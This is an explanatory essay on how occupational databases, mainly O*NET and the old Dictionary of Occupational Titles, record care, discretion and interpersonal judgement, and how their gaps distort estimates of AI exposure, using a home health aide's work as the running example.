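# How occupational task databases measure interpersonal work, and what that does to estimates of AI exposure

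## Occupational task databases, AI exposure and interpersonal work

An occupational task database describes what people in each job do and what the work requires. Most research on artificial intelligence and work relies on O*NET, the Occupational Information Network of the US Department of Labor. Economists and computer scientists compare its descriptions with what AI systems can do to compute an exposure score for each occupation, an estimate of how far AI could perform or speed up its work. Anything the database leaves out is also missing from the scores. This is a particular concern for interpersonal work, which is work whose result depends on an interaction with another person, as in nursing, teaching, selling or settling a dispute.

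A home health aide may arrive to bathe a client with dementia who is frightened of the water and refuses. The aide might sit down, talk about something else for a while, let the client feel that the water is warm, wash the face and hands first, and leave the hair for another day. O*NET's *Home Health Aides* page, as it stood in January 2026, lists this work as "Bathe patients," a core task with an importance of 82 out of 100.

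The full list covers more of the interpersonal work than that one line does. Among its 17 statements, one covers entertaining patients, talking with them and reading to them for the sake of their mental health (importance 77), and another covers emotional support and instruction for patients and families (73). But the list treats talking and washing as separate tasks, although in this case the talking is how the washing gets done. No statement comes close to covering the decision about the hair.

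### What O*NET contains

According to the program's own summary, it has over 900 occupation profiles, covering more than 55,000 jobs. For AI research, the most important part of a profile is the task statement, a one-sentence description of something people do at work. O*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 of them in the August 2026 release, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. A task counts as core if its relevance is at least 67% (roughly, if two thirds of respondents say it applies to their job) and its mean importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. Other rated tasks are supplemental. For home health aides, giving prescribed oral medicine is supplemental even though it has the same importance score as bathing, 82, so under these rules too few respondents must have called it relevant. Two of the aide's statements, on feeding patients and on helping them with the toilet,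 were new and had no ratings.

Each task statement belongs to a single occupation, so task statements are a poor basis for comparing jobs. O*NET provides work activities for such comparisons, which many occupations share and which are organized at three levels. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file groups 2,087 detailed activities under 332 intermediate ones, and groups those under 41 general activities, such as Assisting and Caring for Others. Another O*NET file, *Tasks to DWAs*, contains the 24,087 links between task statements and detailed activities.

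The rest of a profile describes the worker and the setting. It rates 52 abilities, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness, and 35 skills, along with areas of knowledge. Work context covers the conditions of the job, such as how close the worker stands to other people and how often conflicts arise. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the program regrouped everything under the headings Worker, Job and Market in May 2026. According to a technical report from that September, work context would grow from 57 elements to 81, adding subjects like remote work and electronic performance monitoring.

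For the home health aide, O*NET's broader ratings fill in some of what the task list leaves out. Assisting and Caring for Others scores 94, the highest of any work activity for the job, and 77% of respondents report constant contact with others. O*NET therefore contains much of the information about interpersonal work, but as ratings of the whole job that are separate from the statements of what the aide does.

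Researchers still have good reasons to use O*NET. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) found that 16 of the 19 core studies in their review for the O*NET program, *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, used its data. The studies start from different levels of the database. Kochhar's 2023 analysis had people sort the 41 general activities, Felten and colleagues (2021) linked AI applications to the 52 abilities, and Eloundou and colleagues (2024) rated task statements and detailed activities. *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a February 2026 research brief from the International Labour Organization, attributes the database's popularity to the fact that only a few countries have extensive, regularly updated information on tasks. O*NET also supplies importance ratings, which researchers use to weight task scores when combining them into an occupation score.

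Researchers who want more current data than O*NET's surveys provide still tend to use its categories. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, call O*NET the standard taxonomy of work but note that its surveys update slowly and do not suit research on change over time. They therefore coded 155 million job advertisements to elements of O*NET's model. As a result, a gap in O*NET's categories can carry over into datasets that do not use its surveys.

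### From tasks to exposure

This way of dividing jobs comes from the task approach in labour economics, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A technology takes over some of them, assists with others and leaves the rest alone. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane, who sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual, and argued that automation replaces the routine ones and complements the rest. Acemoglu and Restrepo then built a theory of production in which each task goes either to capital or to labour, and new tasks for people can offset the ones that machines take. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn analysed tasks instead of whole occupations, allowing for the different tasks that people do within one occupation, the share of jobs at high risk of automation fell to between 9% and 14% across OECD countries.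 *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes treating a job as a bundle of separate tasks as a limitation. It points to work by Demirer and colleagues, in which AI takes over adjoining steps in a chain and firms then regroup what remains into new jobs. On that view, the order of tasks matters as well as what AI can do with each one. In the bath example, the aide cannot wash the client first and reassure them afterwards.

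Researchers estimate exposure by comparing AI's abilities with a job's bundle of tasks. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, defines exposure broadly as the potential for AI to interact with a job, and says the scores are conjecture, not measurement. The ILO's brief first defines it more narrowly, as the extent to which AI can substitute for humans in specific tasks, but later concedes that the term has no shared meaning. Some researchers use it to mean automation risk, some the potential for augmentation, and some only the potential for change.

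The disagreement affects the results. In the ILO's comparison, low-paid jobs tend to be more exposed on Frey and Osborne's 2017 score, which has a correlation of −0.56 with wages, while high-paid jobs tend to be more exposed on a score by Felten and colleagues, which has a correlation of 0.54. The different readings all involve technical overlap between what AI can do and the work that makes up an occupation.

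Overlap between a job's tasks and what AI can do does not by itself establish adoption, automation, augmentation or job loss. The aide's most important task, rated 87, is keeping records of a patient's condition and progress to discuss with a supervisor. If a tool that turns spoken notes into a written record would halve the time this takes, the task is exposed under the test that Eloundou and colleagues use, whether or not anyone owns the tool. Adoption happens when the agency buys the tool and the aides use it. The tool automates the task if it writes and files the record by itself, and augments the aide's work if the aide still writes the record but does it faster or better from the tool's draft. Job loss would follow only if the agency ended up needing fewer aides, and it might not, because the aides could spend the time saved on longer visits, or a lower price could bring in more clients.

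Recent papers vary in how carefully they separate these. *The Capability Ladder* (2026) defines displacement as a net fall in labour demand after substitution and productivity effects are combined. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) builds the separation into its data by first giving each task an exposure level, then labelling only the tasks above a threshold by whether technology mainly substitutes for workers, augments them or does both. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) notes that exposure does not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology or give AI a particular task, or whether a worker will lose a job.

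The ILO lists five limits that apply to every exposure measure, and the first may be the most fundamental. The measures treat today's tasks as fixed, but technology often removes the need for a task without performing it. Typewriter repair skills, for example, became obsolete because offices stopped needing typewriters, not because robots took over the repairs. The scores also leave out wages, the cost of adoption and the extra demand that cheaper production can create. A task may therefore be technically easy to automate but not worth automating where labour is cheap. Adoption also depends on institutions and ethics, which differ between countries. The judgements behind the scores reflect prior expectations, whether they come from experts, workers or a language model. Finally, most of the task data is American, and people with the same job title can do quite different work in other countries.

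For these reasons the ILO wants governments to treat the scores as early warnings of changes in job content, not as forecasts of job losses. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), the longer review behind the brief, makes the same distinction between the feasibility of automating a task and the likelihood and speed of adoption.

The ILO brief includes a map of US occupations in which jobs with similar work activities sit close together. Analytical, administrative and legal jobs form a dense centre, where a shock to one occupation can spill over into its neighbours as displaced workers look for similar jobs. Care jobs lie at the edge, which the ILO thinks gives them some insulation. That may be right, but the links in the map come from O*NET's intermediate work activities, so the distance between care and office work depends partly on how O*NET describes care.

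### Care, discretion and interpersonal judgement

The bath involves at least three things that are easy to confuse. One is care, which is work that attends to another person's needs and develops or sustains that person's health, abilities or wellbeing. Feeding a client who can no longer hold a spoon is care, even if a written plan fixes the menu, the hour and the client's posture, leaving the aide very little to decide.

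Discretion is a worker's authority to choose between courses of action when rules do not settle the case. A benefits officer who may accept a late application for good cause has discretion, and can use it on a paper file without meeting the applicant. Interpersonal judgement is reading a particular person or situation and deciding how to respond. A car salesman who notices that a couple disagree about the price, and stops talking, is using interpersonal judgement, even though he is not caring for them and may have no authority to change the price.

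The difference between discretion and judgement matters most when employers rewrite jobs. A home care agency can remove an aide's discretion over bathing by adding a rule to its manual that aides must bathe every client and wash their hair at every visit. The aide would still need judgement to work out how to get a particular client into the bath on a particular morning.

The O*NET item closest to care is Assisting and Caring for Others. The closest to interpersonal judgement is Social Perceptiveness, the skill of noticing how others react and understanding why, which O*NET rates at 63 for home health aides. The closest to discretion is Freedom to Make Decisions, which measures freedom from supervision in general, so it covers the order of the errands as well as the handling of a refusal. Aides' answers on this item varied widely, with 28% reporting a lot of freedom, 25% some, 26% limited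 and 12% none.

### Four steps from the job to the score

Four steps lead from the aide's work in the client's bathroom to a published exposure score, and care, discretion or judgement can be lost at any of them. The first step is listing the work. If no statement covers a piece of work, no later step in a task-based score can restore it. The list includes the aide's reassurance in a general form. It omits the choice to leave the hair, unless one counts a catch-all statement about performing various duties at the client's request.

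Each occupation is then rated, and a single average has to represent everyone with the title, including aides whose clients are recovering from a hip operation and aides whose clients no longer recognise them. It also matters who gives the ratings. In O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), the sample ratings for knowledge come from people who hold the job, while those for Social Perceptiveness come from eight analysts. Job holders' answers are not always easy to interpret either. When asked about physical proximity, 80% of home health aides said they worked so close to someone that they were almost touching, but 14% chose "I don't work near other people", which is hard to reconcile with the occupation.

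In the third step, a person or a language model judges AI against each item. Under the rubric in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a task has no exposure if more than half of it is physical, or if it depends on in-person interaction that text or actions on a computer cannot replace. "Bathe patients." would surely qualify on physical grounds alone, so the calming would not affect its rating. The statement on emotional support is harder to rate because it combines comfort with instruction on matters such as infant care and healthy meals, and one label has to cover both. A chatbot can explain a healthy meal well, but the rater more or less has to make an assumption about whether it can comfort a frightened person to an equivalent standard.

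Last, researchers add up the exposure ratings. When they weight tasks by importance, the aide's record-keeping (87) counts for more than the bath (82) or the conversation (77), however much of the visit each takes. The sum also treats the three as separate tasks, though an aide may learn most of what belongs in the record by talking to the client during the bath. These problems can push the score in different directions. If the database leaves out work that is hard for AI, the job looks more exposed than it is. But it can look too safe if raters assume that AI can't do any face-to-face work.

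## How O*NET task lists are written, and what workers say they omit

O*NET compiles its task lists from questionnaires, not by watching people work, so they include only work that someone has described. Much of what an aide does to get a frightened client into a bath is hard to describe.

### From a draft list to a rated one

Workers receive a questionnaire that already lists tasks. For each task, they indicate whether it applies to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. They can also write in tasks they think are missing. Workers therefore edit the list more than they write it, and an aide who has no objection to "Bathe patients" will rate it and go to the next task.

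For most occupations, O*NET finds its respondents through their employers. *Summary Brief ONET* (2020) quotes an older Department of Labor account that put the share at about 75% and described a two-stage sample, first of businesses and then of workers within them. For other occupations, O*NET uses occupational experts, such as trainers or supervisors who know the job well. In a request to continue the surveys for another three years, O*NET reported using experts more often because it had trouble collecting data from both employers and employees. It was also sampling more businesses to make up for falling response rates.

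The shift to experts may matter more for interpersonal work than for other kinds. A home care supervisor probably knows the official bathing procedure better than a new aide does, but may not know what the aide says to a client at the bathroom door, because the two are seldom in the house together.

O*NET's task ratings come from small samples, which Meisenbacher and colleagues count among the database's weaknesses. In the example rows O*NET gives for its task file, with data from August 2023, 50 or 51 sheet metal workers responded to each statement. Fifty answers are enough for a rough average, but they are an unreliable basis for the cut-off that separates core tasks from supplemental ones.

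O*NET classes a task as core only if at least 67% of respondents rate it relevant. With 50 respondents, the threshold is 34 people, so one person's answer can decide the classification. Even if the 50 were a simple random sample, an estimate of 67% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and two-stage samples are usually less precise.

The rule also lets low relevance override high importance. Suppose that 60% of aides have clients with dementia, and that all of those aides consider calming these clients the most important thing they do. A task statement about calming them would be supplemental, while one about a chore that 70% of aides do and rate as moderately important on average would be core. The label can also affect exposure scores. Putka and colleagues note that Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks more weight than supplemental ones.

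The frequency scale has seven categories, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". These work well for recording how often an aide gives baths, but badly for continuous attention. An aide who watches a client's breathing for a whole visit can only choose "Hourly or more", the same answer as for a task that takes one minute of each hour.

Researchers also use the frequency ratings to decide which tasks to study. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of what AI agents could automate or assist with, started with 18,796 task statements. It kept only tasks that were labelled core or supplemental and that people do more than monthly, and used a language model to select computer work, which left 2,131 tasks. The frequency filter makes sense for a study of everyday computer work, but it removes rare events however important they are, such as a school counsellor seeing a suicidal pupil,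 which may happen only once a year.

### How new tasks get in

O*NET addresses omissions by asking job holders and experts to write in missing tasks. "Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System" (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program reviews these suggestions to decide whether an occupation needs a new task. If it does, the program publishes the new statement as an "emerging task" and includes it in later surveys to collect ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. The revised process uses language-processing software for some of the review.

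A new task can therefore go unrated in the database for some time, as with the aide's statements on feeding and toileting. Both are basic parts of the job, so the gaps in a list can include routine physical care as well as subtle or emotional work. Until the ratings are added, a researcher who weights tasks by importance has to drop such statements or invent weights for them.

For interpersonal work, the difficulty comes earlier, because someone has to notice that the work is missing from the list and then describe it in a form that reviewers will recognise as a separate task. Reviewers readily accept "Help patients use the toilet". An aide who writes "getting her to trust me before I touch her" is also describing real work, but a reviewer could reasonably decide that it belongs under bathing. Klein and colleagues' summary does not break down accepted and rejected suggestions by type, so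 we can only guess how often this happens.

O*NET listed 19,281 task statements when release 28.2 was current, 18,796 in release 29.2, and 18,838 in August 2026. The total fell overall, so the program evidently removes or merges statements as well as adding them.

Task lists are updated less often than the release schedule suggests. O*NET publishes a new version of the database every quarter, and it described 886 occupations as updated in February 2026. But it listed changes to vocational interests, job titles and job zones, which group occupations by how much preparation they need. It listed no changes to tasks.

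New survey answers arrive more slowly. O*NET's web page *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* reports that release 30.1 updated 78 occupations with data from job holders and experts. An earlier version of the page gave 100 for release 26.1. SkillTRAN (2025), a company that commented publicly on a different federal survey, put O*NET's average at about 100 occupations a year. If the program updated its roughly 900 occupations strictly in turn, a full round at these rates would take nine to twelve years.

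A delay of that length affects the importance ratings even when the task statements are still accurate. If an agency buys software that writes most of an aide's records, the aide may spend the time saved on conversation. The old ratings would still reflect the job before the software, and an exposure study would use them to estimate what the software might do.

### What fits into a task statement

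Task statements tend to consist of a verb, an object and, often, a purpose. One of O*NET's examples for sheet metal workers describes fabricating ducts for heating and cooling systems, with greater efficiency as the purpose. This format suits duct-making well because the work has a beginning and an end and produces a physical object. Two workers in different states who read the statement will think of much the same activity, so it makes sense to average their answers.

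Other work fits the pattern less well. The same set of examples includes "Maintain equipment, making repairs or modifications when necessary." Most of the judgement in that task is in deciding when a repair or modification is necessary, such as whether a noise in a machine is worth stopping for. But the statement is worded as if necessity were a condition that is either present or not.

Another example is "Hire, train, or supervise new employees or apprentices." This covers three quite different ways of dealing with people in eight words, while the statement on fastening seams names eight ways of joining metal, including rivets and solder. A sheet metal worker's list is unlikely to focus on people, and seven example rows prove little about the database. But they do show that it is much easier to be specific about methods with standard names than about the ways of telling an apprentice that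 a joint is bad, which have no agreed vocabulary.

The aide's work shows what happens in a job where the dealings with people are central. This is how parts of a visit relate to the 17 statements in O*NET's list for home health aides:

| Part of the aide's work | Place in the task list |
|---|---|
| Washing the client | Named: "Bathe patients." |
| Conversation | Named, as a way to keep patients mentally well |
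| Comforting the client or family | Named, in the same statement as practical instruction |
| Noticing that the client is weaker than last week | Implied by keeping records of condition and progress |
| Getting the client to agree to a bath | Implied, at most, by bathing |
| Waiting for a better moment to try | Absent |
| Building up trust over months of visits | Absent |
| Staying calm when the client shouts | Absent |

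The O*NET task list for aides covers care better than critics of task data might expect. It mostly omits things that an aide does during another task or over many visits. For example, waiting for a better moment to bathe a client is part of bathing that client well, but it produces no separate result. The list also omits building trust, which happens over many visits rather than in any single one.

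Child protection work has the same difficulty, with more at stake. Suppose a social worker visits a mother after a school reports bruises on her son. Task statements could easily cover the interview, the safety assessment, the case report and moving the boy to a foster home. But the mother may talk openly only because the social worker waited until her boyfriend had left the room. And the hardest decision of the day may be to leave the boy where he is and come back on Thursday. A list of acts can easily include placing a child in foster care, but it has no natural place for deciding against it, though both decisions take the same discretion and the same reading of the family.

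Listing tasks as separate acts makes sense because they are easier to rate consistently. If O*NET asked workers whether they build trust, nearly everyone from surgeons to estate agents would say yes, and the answers would hardly distinguish one job from another. O*NET leaves qualities needed throughout a job to its broader ratings.

### TaskNet: asking workers from scratch

Interviews can show what workers mention when they don't start from an existing list. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026), a November working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used interviews to build new task lists for six occupations. Phil Lewis of the National Center for O*NET Development co-wrote *TaskNet*, the emerging-tasks report, and the review by Putka and colleagues.

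*Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how an interview system collected accounts of everyday work from 132 people in six occupations, about 22 per occupation. The interviews produced 2,726 task reports, about 21 per person. The system put the reports into a standard form and combined them into 202 statements. O*NET's analysts accepted these statements, though that does not mean all 202 are now in the public database. Another 318 workers in the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

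Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. The other 65 presumably matched O*NET more or less as it stood. The researchers also checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews were not used to build TaskNet. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) gives the size of the O*NET list and the result of a second check, against job advertisements.

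| | TaskNet | O*NET |
|---|---|---|
| Statements for the six occupations | 202 | 118 |
| Share of held-out workers' task reports covered | 89% | 79% |
| Share of activities in job advertisements covered | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The 79 new statements make up 39% of TaskNet's list, but the check on held-out workers suggests that O*NET omits a smaller share of what workers do. O*NET already covered 79% of the tasks they reported, and TaskNet raised this by 10 percentage points with a list 71% longer. Many of the new statements must therefore describe work that comes up fairly rarely, or split up work that O*NET describes more broadly. For an exposure score, the share of work that is missing matters more than the number of missing statements.

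The 10-point gain may slightly overstate TaskNet's advantage. The held-out workers gave the same kind of interview as the workers whose accounts went into the list, so they probably described their work in similar terms. Against job advertisements, TaskNet's lead shrinks to 2.3 points. The extra tasks may still be important, since employers have little reason to advertise everything a job involves, but the size of O*NET's gap depends a lot on what O*NET is compared with.

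O*NET's list also contains tasks that TaskNet's lacks. According to EconoTimes, TaskNet matched 75% of O*NET's 118 statements, leaving about 30 unmatched. Some of these may describe work that is no longer done, and others may be tasks that no interviewee mentioned. If one worker in twenty would mention a given task, there is about a one in three chance that none of 22 interviewees will. A questionnaire that lists tasks is better at catching these, because respondents only have to recognise them.

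Nordqvist and EconoTimes do not report how many of the 79 missing tasks are interpersonal, which would be the most useful figure here, and they do not name the six occupations. EconoTimes does mention a post in which Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI systems, said that AI adoption had created or reshaped five tasks. The examples were designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material, so software and legal work were probably among the six. Because only five tasks are involved, new AI work accounts for little of the gap.

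Mercor has also been recruiting for what it calls a new and more accurate version of O*NET. Its advertisements include *Software Developer*, *Lawyer*, *Personal Care Aide* and *Elementary School Teacher (Except Special Education)*. None of them establishes that the occupation was one of TaskNet's six, so it is unclear whether TaskNet studied any care job. The 79 new statements are evidence that O*NET's lists have gaps, but until someone sorts them by type, they are not evidence that the missing tasks are care work.

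The advertisements also suggest that the method could miss some interpersonal work. The one for care aides requires at least four years' experience in the job and offers a survey or interview of up to 30 minutes. Experienced aides know the work best, but they may have stopped noticing how they calm people down. An aide who reports "I gave her a bath" has left out the same things as the O*NET list. If workers in the held-out sample also leave them out, the omission won't affect the 89% coverage figure, which is a share of what workers report.

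The effect on exposure estimates went in both directions, which suggests that the tasks O*NET omits are not all human work that AI cannot do. One missing task, evaluating an AI system, is new work for a person, but others can be paperwork that a language model does easily. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing tasks are more or less exposed than those already on the list.

### Why O*NET still has a case

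A list built from 132 interviews included 79 new tasks, which raises the question of why researchers should keep using O*NET. Putka and colleagues defend it because its data come from people who do the work, through a long-running program with quality controls. Job advertisements, by contrast, have no common standard for how much an employer should write about a job, and Putka and colleagues regard them as partly a form of marketing. They concede that advertisements are more current and show differences between jobs with the same title.

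They wrote their review for the O*NET program, so they are not neutral, but TaskNet's results mostly support them on this point. Despite its small samples and slow updates, O*NET covered nearly four fifths of what a new group of workers reported. A researcher can also learn more about the work from O*NET's 17 statements than from an agency's advertisement for a "compassionate caregiver." The case is weaker for work that respondents do not think of as a task, because quality controls on the answers cannot make up for a missing question.

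### Work that is not a task

Besides pointing out gaps in the task lists, Putka and colleagues call most exposure research "task-centric" and argue that it ignores much of what work psychologists mean by job performance. Since the 1990s, these psychologists have distinguished task performance, the core technical work of a job, from contextual performance, behaviour that supports the people and the organisation around it. Exposure studies leave out nearly all contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, volunteering to mentor junior staff and putting in more effort than the job formally requires.

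The review infers that research may have overstated AI's ability to automate or augment jobs, because a score that counts only tasks will be too high if AI affects contextual performance much less than it affects tasks. The reviewers "anticipate" this difference but offer no measurement of it.

The expectation is plausible for some behaviour. A colleague who stays on when a night shift is short-staffed is useful partly because they know the patients and are already in the building. The expectation is less convincing for mentoring, because a new employee who would once have asked the person at the next desk how to fill in a form can now ask a chatbot. AI would then be taking over some contextual performance that nobody had listed as a task or decided to automate.

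Contextual performance also overlaps only partly with care. Calming a client so that a bath can go ahead is part of an aide's core work. Calling a colleague that evening to explain that the client likes to feel the water first would be contextual performance. Measuring contextual performance would capture the phone call, which matters, but how well the data captured the calming would still depend on the task statements.

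Putka and colleagues propose 16 indices of AI's impact for O*NET. Four would cover contextual performance alone, and two would combine it with tasks. They also propose pairs of indices that rate an occupation as a whole instead of summing task scores, because a sum can miss how tasks depend on each other.

O*NET has no lists of contextual behaviour for its occupations, so the proposal is to have language models write them and then rate how far AI could automate or augment each item. The models might well produce sensible lists. But O*NET's main advantage over other sources is that workers have checked its descriptions, and the plan does not currently include a survey asking workers which of these behaviours their jobs involve.

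The proposed indices also leave out motivation, which the reviewers define as the choice to make an effort and keep it up. They consider it less relevant to how well a job can be done at best, and doubt that it applies to AI in the same way. Leaving it out is reasonable when comparing what people and machines can do, but in home care the quality of a visit may depend largely on whether the aide is still patient after the fourth refusal that week.

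## How O*NET rates care, discretion and social skill

Building trust and waiting for a better moment are hard to describe as tasks, so O*NET covers most such qualities in its ratings of whole occupations. These ratings replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the Department of Labor first published in 1939 and last updated in 1991, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Classifying jobs*. Two critics wrote a report about the low grades the Dictionary gave some care jobs. The official review that followed is still a good guide to the mistakes analysts can make when they rate work with people.

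### Data, people and things

The Dictionary's third edition, from 1965, introduced grades for how complex a job's dealings were with data, people and things, according to the National Academies. Analysts gave each a digit, with lower digits for more complex work, and put the three digits at the end of the job's code. The fourth edition added three more digits after them, so they became the middle three. The people scale in that edition ran from mentoring (0) through negotiating (1), instructing (2), supervising (3), diverting, or amusing people (4), persuading (5), speaking or signalling (6) and serving (7) to taking instructions and helping (8).

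Most of what an aide does with a frightened client would count as serving, which the Dictionary defined as attending to the needs or wishes of people, or the needs of animals. This scale rates a comedian's work with people as more complex than the aide's. According to an appendix to the Dictionary, the order of the people functions was somewhat arbitrary, but an employment office counsellor who looked up a code saw only the digit, without that caveat.

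In *Women's Work: Up From .878*, Witt and Naherny (1975) reviewed how the third edition treated jobs traditionally held by women. The title refers to one of the edition's codes, in which the two 8s meant that a job had "no significant relationship" to data or to things, and the 7 meant that it involved serving people.

In *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles as a Source of Occupational Information*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1980 review, Cain thought a few examples were enough to justify the complaint. Analysts had rated Nursery School Teacher and Practical Nurse, a job common in nursing homes, as having minimal or no significant relationship to data, people and things. They had rated Dog Pound Attendant as more complex. A practical nurse takes temperatures and changes dressings, so the ratings were wrong about data and things as well as people.

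The Department dropped the "no significant relationship" category from the fourth edition, published in 1977, in response to the charge of sex bias. Cain compared the old and new grades for the jobs of 60,441 people in a 1971 labour survey. Over 90% of the grades had stayed the same, apart from changes required by dropping the category. The main improvement was in the grades for women's work with things, and much of it came from office machines. Typing, for example, went from an 8 to a 2, "operating-controlling". Average grades for men and women were now close, and Cain concluded that the fourth edition did not undervalue women's work.

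We can't infer much about care from that conclusion. The average score for working women can rise because typists' scores rise, even if childcare workers' scores stay the same. Cain acknowledged that she had no independent measure of how complex a job is. The outside evidence she cited included job prestige, which would have the same bias if people look down on care.

The fourth edition's entry for childcare suggests that little had changed there. *Nursery School Attendant*, a title that also covered day care workers, has the middle digits 677. The job used to be a .878, but the Department had since removed the 8s, leaving 6 as the lowest grade for data and 7 as the lowest for things, so its rating had barely risen. According to the description, the attendant leads games, reads aloud, teaches painting and songs, directs children in eating and toileting, and maintains discipline. The teaching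 alone arguably warrants instructing (2), but the grade for people is serving (7).

The fourth-edition codes for three jobs show how the system compared them:

| Job in the Dictionary | Digits | Data | People | Things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery School Attendant | 677 | Comparing | Serving | Handling |
| Nurse, General Duty | 364 | Compiling | Speaking or signalling | Manipulating |
| Manager, Sales | 167 | Coordinating | Speaking or signalling | Handling |

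The nurse and the sales manager have the same grade for working with people. The digits show that the manager does more complex work with data and the nurse does more complex work with things, but not that the nurse spends the day with sick people.

### What the people grade measured

Cain also used factor analysis, which groups ratings that tend to rise and fall together, to reduce the Dictionary's 44 ratings to six dimensions. One was management, and another was a small group of ratings that she labelled interpersonal skills. A loading shows how strongly a rating goes with a dimension, with 1 as the maximum. The people grade had a loading of 0.70 on management, 0.47 on the general complexity of the work, and only 0.17 on interpersonal skills. So a job ranked high on the people scale mainly because the worker directed others, and sensitivity to feelings mattered little.

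Experienced analysts from seven field centres rated 24 written job descriptions, two for each occupation. The people grade was one of the most reliable they gave, at 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between occupations. But it was much less reliable for service jobs (0.67) than for manufacturing jobs (0.91).

The choice of description accounted for a little under half of that gap. When Cain counted differences between two descriptions of the same occupation as real differences instead of error, reliability rose to 0.80 for service jobs and, by a smaller amount, to 0.93 for manufacturing jobs. These figures are rough because they cover only a dozen occupations, but they fit what one would expect of care. Two people who operate the same kind of press deal with others in much the same way, while one practical nurse may work on a surgical ward and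 another with people who no longer speak.

Analysts could have dealt with this by studying many jobs under each service title, but they mostly did not. Cain estimated that 64% of fourth-edition titles rested either on an old definition that nobody seemed to have checked or on new analysis of one or two jobs. Analysts also favoured factories, which made up 67% of the workplaces in the records Cain examined but only 8% of American workplaces. Service occupations employed 16% of the labour force but accounted for 4% of the titles.

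### What O*NET asks instead

O*NET, which the Department launched in 1998, replaced the single digit for people with many separate ratings. Raters score each work activity or skill for its importance to the job, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). If they score it above 1, they also rate the level the job requires, on a scale that goes up to 7 and has examples of work printed along it. Ratings of work context, such as Freedom to Make Decisions, have five possible answers and no examples. O*NET converts most of these ratings to a score out of 100 on its public pages.

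The items closest to care, social skill and discretion are below. Each is shown with its lowest and highest examples from O*NET's long-standing questionnaires, or with the two extreme answers if it has no examples.

| Item | Who rates it | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting and Caring for Others | Workers or experts | Helping a co-worker finish an assignment | Caring for seriously injured people in an emergency room |
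| Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others | Workers or experts | Apologising to a customer for a long wait | Negotiating a major labour contract |
| Social Perceptiveness | Analysts | Noticing that customers are angry about a wait | Counselling depressed patients in a crisis |
| Persuasion | Analysts | Asking for charitable donations | Changing a jury's opinion in a complex case |
| Negotiation | Analysts | Justifying a change of schedule to a manager | Negotiating a treaty as an ambassador |
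| Service Orientation | Analysts | Offering customers coffee | Directing a relief agency in a disaster area |
| Judgment and Decision Making | Analysts | Deciding how a break will affect the flow of work | Deciding whether a manufacturer should invest in robots |
| Freedom to Make Decisions | Workers or experts | No freedom | A lot of freedom |
| Determine Tasks, Priorities and Goals | Workers or experts | No freedom | A lot of freedom |

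This is a large improvement on the Dictionary's single digit. A job can now score high for caring without anyone having to decide whether caring is more or less complex than persuading, and importance is rated separately from level. Home health aides, for example, score 94 out of 100 for the importance of Assisting and Caring for Others, and the Dictionary had no way to record anything like that.

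The examples on the level scales are less reassuring. Service Orientation means actively looking for ways to help people, but its top example is running a relief agency, which is mostly administration. An aide who notices that a client is cold and fetches a blanket fits that definition, but the nearest example is offering coffee. The high example for Persuasion is a trial, and the one for Negotiation is a treaty. Getting a man with dementia to take his tablets can be harder than persuading a reasonable jury, but a rater who goes by resemblance to these examples will rate it low. The level scales may therefore partly measure the prestige of the setting, as the Dictionary's grade for work with people partly measured management.

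Social Perceptiveness is a better scale for rating the aide's work. Its top example, counselling depressed patients in a crisis, is difficult because of the patients' state, so a rater can compare the aide's work with it. Assisting and Caring for Others combines personal assistance, medical attention and emotional support, and its examples get harder mainly as the medical need gets more urgent. The scale has no obvious place for sitting with someone who is dying and needs no treatment.

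### Abilities without a social group

Social skill appears among O*NET's skills, work activities and work context, but not among its abilities. O*NET treats abilities as lasting characteristics of a person and sorts the 52 of them into four groups: 21 cognitive, 10 psychomotor (control of movement), 9 physical and 12 sensory. The abilities closest to dealing with people concern speech and language. Oral Comprehension is in the cognitive group, and Speech Recognition and Speech Clarity are in the sensory group.

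An aide uses all three abilities with a frightened client, but they cover only understanding the words and being understood. A client who says "I had a bath yesterday" may mean that she is afraid of falling. Noticing that is Social Perceptiveness, which O*NET classes as a skill rather than an ability. An exposure score based on abilities alone, like the one by Felten and colleagues, therefore has no direct measure of it.

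The gap is understandable, because psychologists had spent decades testing memory, reaction time and strength before O*NET existed, but agreed much less about whether social ability is one thing, several things or partly personality. O*NET put the more personality-like traits, such as self-control, in a separate group called work styles.

The National Academies panel that reviewed O*NET concluded in *A Database for a Changing Economy* (Tippins and Hilton, 2010) that the ability ratings rest on a long history of research into what human abilities are and how to measure them, while many of the skills lack such an extensive research base. O*NET classes Social Perceptiveness, Persuasion, Negotiation and Service Orientation as skills. The abilities, the part of O*NET with the strongest scientific footing, include no social items, and most of the social items researchers use come from a part the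 panel considered weaker.

The panel still thought O*NET was worth keeping, calling it "used and useful". It wanted the Department to spend its money on collecting good data, leave most new applications to others, and set up a board of senior scientists to choose what research the database needed.

### Who gives the ratings

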